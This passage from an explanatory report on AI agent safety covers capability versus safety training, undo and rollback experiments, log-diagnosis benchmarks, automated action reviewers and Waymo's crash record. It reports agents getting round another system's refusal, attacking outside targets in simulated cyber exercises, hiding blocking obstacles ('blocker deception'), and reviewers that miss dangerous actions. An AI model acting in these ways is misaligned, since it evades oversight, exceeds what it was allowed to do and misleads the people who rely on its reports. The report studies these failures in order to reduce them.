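Without the policy, replacing Sol with Astra cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 3.4%. Adding the policy to Sol cut them to 8.0%. The policy prevented destructive actions as well as the upgrade did, since no model given the instructions took any, including Luna, the smallest. The policy is on by default, so the most relevant comparison for users is between the rates with it on, 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

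The instructions did little to reduce some hazards. For example, Astra leaked data in 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it. The figures don't show how carefully real users would answer the agent's questions.

Astra was also less likely than Sol to try to get round refusals and warnings. In one test, a second AI system had just refused to let the agent run a command. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while Astra never did. In another test, the agent met a warning such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so Astra could not have learned its behaviour from them.

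The UK's AI Security Institute found worse behaviour in a different simulation. It gave Astra very difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some of these attacks inserted malicious code into software that other people use. When an added instruction ruled out internet access more explicitly, the same model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), about one-thirtieth as often. No real systems were involved, and Astra often reasoned that the exercise might be simulated.

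Results for the next version were also mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduce it.

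An omission like this can prevent people from using a working undo mechanism in time. Suppose an airline asks its agent to update fares from a spreadsheet that turns out to be missing. If the agent uses last month's fares and reports only that it is finished, the manager has no reason to check them before customers start buying tickets at the wrong price. If the agent also mentions the missing file, the manager can correct the fares before then.

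### Why these comparisons can't isolate capability

Every new model in these comparisons differed from the old one in more than capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to leave users' edits alone, GPT-5.5 to undo its own changes, and GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without extra instructions. For Astra, it changed everything from the composition of the initial training data to the grading of the model's actions, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training. The difference between two generations is therefore the sum of several effects:

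observed change = effect of capability + effect of safety training + effect of changes to the test or its instructions

A single measured difference can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety training. Astra's better conduct could mean that a more capable model better understands what people want. It could equally mean that greater capability made the model more inclined to push past obstacles, and safety training more than made up for it. Rabanser and colleagues face the same difficulty. They found that calibration and safety had improved more than consistency. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two, but could not confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

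The results show that capability alone does not determine how safely a model acts. Capability rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and again from Sol to Astra, but severe actions became more common after the first upgrade and less common after the second, so something else must have affected the outcome at least once.

Comparing models of the same generation shows the effect of capability somewhat more clearly. OpenAI released Sol, Terra and Luna together, and describes Sol as the flagship and Terra as a capable, cheaper option. In the test of overwriting, the larger models did better: Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. In the simulated workplaces, Terra had the fewest harmful outcomes, and Sol had the most once the confirmation policy was in place. This suggests that extra capability helps with some hazards and not others, but the three models may have been trained differently, and a weaker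 model may sometimes avoid harm only because it fails before it can cause any.

### A test that could separate them

To separate the two effects, researchers could take a weaker and a stronger model and prepare two versions of each, one with a particular course of safety training and one without. All four versions would get the same tasks, tools, permissions and instructions. The results might look like these invented figures for the share of tasks with a harmful action:

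| | Without the safety training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 8% | 4% |
| Stronger model | 10% | 2% |

Without the training, the stronger model does more harm than the weaker one. But it also benefits more from the training, which prevents harm in 8% of its tasks and in only 4% of the weaker model's. In this example, greater capability reduces harm only in combination with the right training. With other figures, it could reduce harm both with and without the training, or in neither case. A developer that compared only its old model without the training and its new model with it would see harm fall from 8% to 2% of tasks, and might credit capability.

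The researchers would need to judge harm from the final state of the files and accounts, since models may differ in how much their written reasoning reveals. They should also start some tests at the point where the model has a reason to act unsafely, as OpenAI did when it began runs just after another system had refused a command. Otherwise a weak model will appear safe because it never reaches that point.

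Comparing rates of rare harm requires a very large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.10% and 0.05%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 47,000 runs of each of four versions, or 188,000 in all. If the tasks contain enough traps to raise the rates to 10% and 5%, about 430 runs of each version are enough, but researchers could learn little from those rates about how often harm occurs in ordinary work.

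Outsiders would find this experiment hard to run on leading models because they seldom have access to versions without safety training. It would be simpler to use a single model and vary only how long it reasons before acting, which changes its ability to solve problems but not its training. This could also test OpenAI's suspicion about Sol. If Sol takes more severe actions at its highest reasoning setting than at lower ones on the same tasks, a difference in safety training can't be the reason.

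## Experiments with undo and with reading logs

Every model in the tests above sometimes behaved badly, so an operator needs to know how much undo and logs reduce the damage. The removal test could show this, but Ding and colleagues found that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms and almost never measure how well agents recover. The experiments that do measure recovery use quite different metrics, from completed tasks to duplicate payments.

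### Blocking actions that lack an undo path

POLAR, the program by Kang and colleagues, is meant to prevent harm by blocking tool calls whose undo paths score too low. They tested it with six models in three domains of τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. For each of the 18 combinations of model and domain, they ran 50 tasks three times with POLAR and three times without it. The benchmark gives a reward between 0 and 1 for completing a task correctly.

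| Model | Airline, without → with | Retail, without → with | Telecom, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
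| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

POLAR raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. The largest losses were in retail, at 0.24 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.21 for Qwen3.5-27B. A stronger agent makes more correct calls, so a program that blocks correct calls lowers its reward more. The retail refusals mentioned earlier included 150 returns and 103 exchanges that gpt-oss-120B tried to process.

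The gains on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. Because their list for the airline contains none, this version blocked nearly every call that would change a booking. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. For a weak agent, blocking nearly all changes worked as well as checking for an undo path, presumably because the right outcome in some airline tasks is to leave the booking alone.

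Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Suppose an agent is about to cancel the wrong passenger's flight, and POLAR blocks the call. The passenger keeps her seat, but the agent still fails its task, so the reward is 0 with or without the block. If POLAR instead blocks a legitimate refund, the reward falls from 1 to 0, although the refund would have harmed nobody. To count prevented harm, somebody would have to label each of the 1,745 blocked calls with what it would have done, and Kang and colleagues have no such labels.

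### Replaying old runs

Waghmare and Sufi came closer to counting bad actions. They used records of 2,158 earlier benchmark runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to calculate where different rules would have made the agent pause for approval. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

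Their guard requires approval for any action in classes R2 to R4, the classes of action that the agent can't exactly undo by itself. Once the agent has read any data, the guard also requires approval for any action that could send data to a destination outside an approved list. They compared it with a simpler rule that requires approval for every action that changes something, and with another that requires it only for highly damaging actions.

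| Rule | Attack actions it would have paused, of 29 | Approval prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before highly damaging actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard would have caught 11 more attacks than the rule about changes, with only nine more prompts. All 11 depend on the modelling choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak. That choice is reasonable, because an agent can leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it. But if the guard treats fetching a page as ordinary reading, it catches 18 attacks, the same number as the rule about changes.

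The guard may also miss some attacks despite its perfect score on 29 cases. A guard that misses one such attack in ten would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time. The nine extra prompts seem few only because both rules already trigger prompts so often. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, the guard would have interrupted 651, or 85%, at least once.

A replay can't show what anyone would have done after a pause. If the user approves every prompt without reading it, the guard prevents none of the 29 attacks. If the user refuses, the agent may give up or try another route that isn't in the old record. The replay therefore measures only how often a person would have had a chance to prevent harm.

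The guard also depends on how people classify tools, and Sufi's review suggests that people may often disagree, since his ratings matched the registry's for only 75 of 148 tools. His sample included all 31 tools that the registry had put in R1, the class that lets an agent act without asking, but he put only two tools in that class. If his ratings are right, an operator who relied on the registry would let agents act alone in many cases where undo might fail.

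### Restoring the old state can destroy new work

In the file tests described earlier, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git projects and small databases when a colleague made a change between the agent's mistake and the undo. They compared an ordinary undo with one that first checks for later changes.

| Later change by a colleague | Ordinary undo | Undo that checks first |
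|---|---|---|
| Saves a newer version in Git | Takes back the colleague's version and leaves the agent's | Takes back neither |
| Adds a row to a table the agent created | Deletes the row with the table | Leaves the table and the row |

The Git case is more awkward because the usual command undoes the latest version, which by then was the colleague's. The undo therefore reversed the colleague's work in the project's history and left the mistake in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

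Checking first protected the colleague's work in both situations, but it left the mistake for somebody to fix by hand. The researchers chose the situations to expose such problems and tried each with only two variants, so the trials do not measure how often colleagues' changes interfere with undo at a real company.

### Agents that try, check and go back

Other researchers let the agent act and then reverse the action if it doesn't work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *STRATUS*, to repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to repair it. If the repair makes things worse, a fourth, the undo agent, reverses it.

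STRATUS needs a definition of "worse", so it calculates the severity of the fault before and after each attempt:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each problem matters. If all three are 1, then ten alerts, three broken guarantees and two failed machines give a severity of 15. STRATUS keeps a repair only if severity is no higher than before. Suppose the agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises to 30. STRATUS then works backwards through a list of the agent's changes and undoes each one, which returns severity to 15. An attempt can contain at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change the system during the attempt. STRATUS also blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS can move it to backup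 storage instead.

Chen and colleagues prove that under these rules the system never ends an attempt in a worse state than it was in when the fault appeared. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve in practice. It also doesn't cover the system's state during an attempt. In one of their examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair before falling to 9, and customers would experience the system at its worst. The rule also protects only against damage that the severity formula measures. If a repair corrupts customer records without setting off an alert, severity stays the same and STRATUS keeps the change.

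With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the best competing system solved 6. With only one attempt per problem, it solved 2. When it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, it solved 3, so most of the benefit came from combining retries with undo. But undo didn't make up for a weak model, as STRATUS solved only 3 of the 13 problems with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

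STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in another benchmark, ITBench, but that result is less convincing. In eight of the problems it only restarted the failing components, which worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart. Restarting would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to long engineering tasks on a computer. Each time the model makes a decision, the program saves the files in the agent's workspace and the text the model is working from. An agent that gets stuck can restore both to an earlier point it chooses. It also writes itself a note about what went wrong, which remains after the files and text are restored.

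In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed, without changing any. It ran the cataloguing tool with a wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones. Without rewinding, the agent tried to recreate the malformed files, but its versions didn't match the originals. With rewinding, it went back to just before the cataloguing, which restored the originals and kept the finished repairs.

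On 82 tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the program at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the model's text | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the model's text but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the model's text was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then worked from an outdated account of its files, much like the agent in the earlier example that forgot it had paid a supplier and paid again.

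Keeping a lesson from the failed attempt also helped in a similar system, described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated science laboratory, an ordinary agent based on DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of its tasks. The completion rate was 69.4% when the agent went back to an earlier state without keeping a lesson, 70.5% when it kept a lesson without going back, and 76.8% when it did both.

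Extra attempts could explain some of AgentRewind's gain, but a further test makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 stuck runs and continued each from the same point, once with rewinding and once without. The agent completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

The experiment made mistakes easy to notice because an automatic checker reported the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work. Few companies have a checker that covers every requirement in advance, and an agent that hasn't detected a mistake has no reason to go back. AgentRewind also can't reverse anything outside the workspace, such as an email or a payment.

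### Finding the fault in a log

If no checker reports a mistake, somebody has to find it in the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could help. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent, but only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

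People also found the job hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the logs, nearly half an hour per log, and were at first unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find and classify every error in a log. Its 148 logs come from research and coding tasks and contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research logs and 5% on the coding logs. The models struggled partly because the logs were long. The coding logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and some logs were too long for any of the models to read at once.

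By 2026 the best result on TRAIL was much higher, mainly because the job was split into parts rather than because the model was better. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and then look for patterns across the run, such as repeated calls that achieved nothing.

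| Method | Research logs | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole log (2025) | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole log (2026) | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 judges the steps separately (2026) | 62% | 64% |

These percentages are the share of reported errors that match an error the experts had marked, in both location and type. Errors that the model misses don't lower the score. If a log contains ten errors and the model reports five, three of them correctly, it scores 60% even though it missed seven. The result therefore suggests that an investigator can trust most of the errors the method reports, but not that a log with no reported errors is clean.

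Newer benchmarks avoid some of the uncertainty about the right answer. *ReCast* (2026) describes one called Who&When Pro. Its designers inserted a single error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know where each failure began. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes itself.

Most of these logs come from runs already known to have gone wrong. All the runs in Who&When failed, and 144 of TRAIL's 148 logs contain at least one error. In an airline's logs, by contrast, nearly all the agent's actions are correct. Suppose a checking program reads the logs of 10,000 booking changes a month, ten of them wrong. It catches eight of the ten but also flags 2% of the correct changes, about 200 false alarms. If a clerk needs half an hour to check each of the 208 flags, the work takes 104 hours. At €25 an hour this costs €2,600, while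 correcting the eight bookings saves €2,400, or €300 each.

Shorter, clearer logs would change the result. If the entry for each booking change includes the passenger's request and the old and new dates, the clerk may need only three minutes per flag, which would reduce the cost to €260. But an error can be reversed only if the clerk diagnoses it correctly before the undo window closes.

Undo doesn't always require a diagnosis. In a separate set of 26 problems, STRATUS with GPT-4o identified the cause of the fault in only about a third, but it could still reverse failed repairs because it had a list of its own changes and the earlier states. A program can use such a list within seconds, even if no person could explain in time what went wrong. This method also reverses good changes, as restoring a snapshot does. That is acceptable for STRATUS because nothing else may change the system during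 a repair, but an airline's clerks can't stop work whenever an agent tries something.

### Does any of this measure harm avoided?

None of these experiments counts harm directly, and in each of them harm could change while the result stayed the same.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | How harm could differ with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Reward for completed tasks | A wrong cancellation and a harmless refusal can both score 0 |
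| Waghmare and Sufi, replay | Attack actions that trigger a prompt | The user may approve or refuse |
| Waghmare and Sufi, reversals | Mistakes removed and later work kept | Somebody may already have acted on the wrong data |
| Chen and colleagues | Cloud faults repaired | A failed repair may leave the service as it was or much worse |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Tasks that meet every requirement | The agent may have sent a wrong email before it went back |
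| Madvil and colleagues | Reported errors that are correct | The report may come before or after the undo window closes |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts duplicate actions such as double charges. It studies what happens when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

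The researchers ran 12 simulated workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When a model could complete the normal run, it recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. Simply repeating the request caused a duplicate in 53.3% of runs.

More recent commercial models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed about as many normal runs as the Llama models, but when it repeated requests, it caused duplicates in 65.6% of runs. A model can therefore be good at the ordinary task and still charge customers twice because the confirmation it needs never arrives. The test covered only 12 workflows, which is too few to establish that the newer model is worse.

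Changing the services solved most of the problem. Sah and colleagues attached an identifier to each request and had every service record the identifiers it had handled, so that a repeated request didn't repeat the action. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and another commercial model, GLM-5.2, duplicates fell from 58.4% of runs to none, and the agents recovered in 97.2% of the runs they could complete normally.

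This is the removal test with an outcome close to harm, and the record clearly affects it. The record is much simpler than an audit log, and it works because a program checks it before acting. It prevents the second payment, so nobody has to notice and refund it.

Sah and colleagues' figures still don't estimate harm in a real company, because every faulted run contained a lost confirmation and a duplicate could be anything from a second message to a second wire transfer. Suppose an airline's agent makes 10,000 payments a month and one confirmation in 10,000 gets lost. If repeating the request causes a duplicate 58.4% of the time, the agent makes about seven duplicate payments a year. If each is for €300, preventing them with the record would save the airline about €2,100 a year.

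## What deployed agents and driverless cars show

Companies that run AI agents can count how often the agents take irreversible actions in daily use, and driverless car companies can also count injuries. Comparing the two is useful because programmers can usually restore damaged code, but nobody can undo a collision.

### One irreversible call in 125

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. A Claude model labelled 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% as involving a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

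A share of 0.8% is one call in 125, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. If every call were equally likely to be irreversible, a job of 500 calls would include about four irreversible ones, and about 2% of such jobs would include none. But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that edits code may make thousands of calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that answers customers' emails may make one in every conversation.

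The 0.8% is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible, perhaps because agents rarely use those tools or mostly use them in harmless ways.

Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their files, so the irreversible share may be higher in fields such as customer service. Anthropic could see only its own customers' traffic. It also couldn't link calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell whether a series of harmless calls added up to something harmful. When the researchers checked labels by hand, they found that the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so they treat the shares of calls with human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review an agent's actions later, where Anthropic can't see it. Many of the riskiest calls appeared to be security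 tests with nothing real at stake.

The 0.8% figure also doesn't measure how much was at stake. Anthropic reports that an outside group, the Social and Language Technologies Lab, studied people's conversations with Claude and found more high-stakes work than earlier research had suggested. The group defines work as high-stakes if it affects other people or is hard to undo.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

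Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

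The extra interruptions are evidence that users weren't just neglecting the agent, but they don't measure how many mistakes users caught. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some cases the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more steering.

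People seem to check less when the work is more complicated. On the public API, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The same combination of a better agent, more ambitious work and less checking made the airline's agent B more harmful in total than agent A. But Anthropic did not measure harm, so we don't know whether the higher success rate made up for the reduced checking.

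### Why companies replaced approval prompts

Approval prompts put the user in the position of Bainbridge's operator, who watches for rare problems and stops noticing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their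 own projects, so developers with something to lose might be more careful.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a separate model review actions before they run. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

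Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter allows most actions, and the reviewer checks the rest more carefully. This second check cuts false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

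OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, adopted similar systems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. The reviewer checks the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route in four of those seven cases and asks the user about the other three, so the user answers three questions instead of 720.

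In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor give the same reason for the change: people stop reading prompts after seeing enough of them. They report that about 7% of chats now have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

| Reviewer | Actions it blocked in ordinary work | Dangerous actions it missed |
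|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by employees | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | No figure | 11% of 1,053 planted commands |
| Codex | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions, rightly or wrongly | No figure |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. The first row covers only 52 real cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

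Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and those who used manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

An independent test was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones.

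Most of these errors came from missing information. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own, so the reviewer had no reason to protect a colleague's. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools returned. Stating the missing rules improved safety more than using a stronger model as the reviewer, which didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same 132 actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In 384 fresh runs with the rules stated, the agents attempted no forbidden actions.

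The companies don't present their reviewers as guarantees. Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls its system "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The best evidence that competence makes agents safer comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Through June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On Waymo's figures, they were in about 182 crashes in which somebody was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

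To estimate what human drivers would have done, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

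When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers, because counting each human collision only once would make its cars look worse than they are.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing the mix of crash types, a method that needs no mileage data but can't show whether crashes are rarer overall.

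In the newest data, injury crashes at intersections involving Waymo's cars are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Streetsblog (2026) reports that in an independent study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. So in most of the remaining rear-end crashes, somebody else probably hit the Waymo car. Better driving by Waymo's cars can do less to prevent these crashes, because they also depend on the driver behind.

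That independent study is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the insurers' institute. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file and kept those serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own injury figures, by contrast, show the largest reduction in San Francisco. The measures differ, since IIHS also counted crashes that injured nobody. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may explain the gap.

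IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies didn't disclose their mileage, which they aren't required to do. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier comparison in San Francisco, suggests that Waymo's results don't apply to every driverless car. Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, but its competitor Cruise had a much higher one.

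### Objections to the comparison

Human averages include drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog calls the human standard "way too low" in a headline. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says nobody records how many miles they drive. A comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles doesn't isolate those drivers, but it does include a benchmark of human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features than older cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so newer vehicles explain little of its advantage.

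Waymo's taxis sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. But crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anybody is inside.

Other objections concern how far the result applies. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, and the company's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its cars haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

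More driving could offset some of the benefit. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, so replacing one human-driven mile with up to 5.6 Waymo miles (3.77 ÷ 0.67) would still reduce injury crashes. This threshold differs from Waymo's own, which argues that its service would increase crashes only if total mileage in a city rose by more than 80%. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, even one Waymo mile adds risk on the road.

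### How much of the result is driving skill?

Waymo's crash rate measures the whole service, including remote staff, fallback stops and rules about where the cars may go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants don't steer. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it requests information from them and can reject the answer.

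Seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 1¾ minutes for each of Waymo's roughly 400,000 weekly rides. That is far too little time to drive the cars, but enough to answer a brief question on every trip. Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff help. When Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all refused to say.

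Remote help is too slow to explain how the cars avoid sudden collisions. A message between a car and a remote assistant in the United States takes about 0.15 seconds each way. If the assistant needed one second to decide, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would cover more than 17 metres before the answer arrived. The car itself has to brake when a child runs into the road. Remote help may prevent problems that develop more slowly, such as a wrong turn into a closed street, but it can also cause them. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

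Driverless cars are often designed to pull over and stop if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. Stopping is the car's safe state, but a stop in the wrong place can be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars.

Waymo also expanded slowly. According to IIHS, it opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, then moved into San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The company tests each new version of its software before release. The cars' sensors record every crash in detail, and engineers can use these records to make improvements, though Waymo doesn't estimate how many crashes this has prevented. The cars are also designed to obey the speed limit, which many human drivers are able to do but choose not to.

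Nobody has published crash rates for the same cars with and without these measures, so the share of the safety gain due to driving skill is unknown. Waymo also combines results from many software versions, so its headline figures can't be used to tell whether a better version crashes less often than an older one. They do show that a highly competent system inside a carefully managed service can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. The car's own driving is a much more plausible explanation than remote assistance for the 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections.

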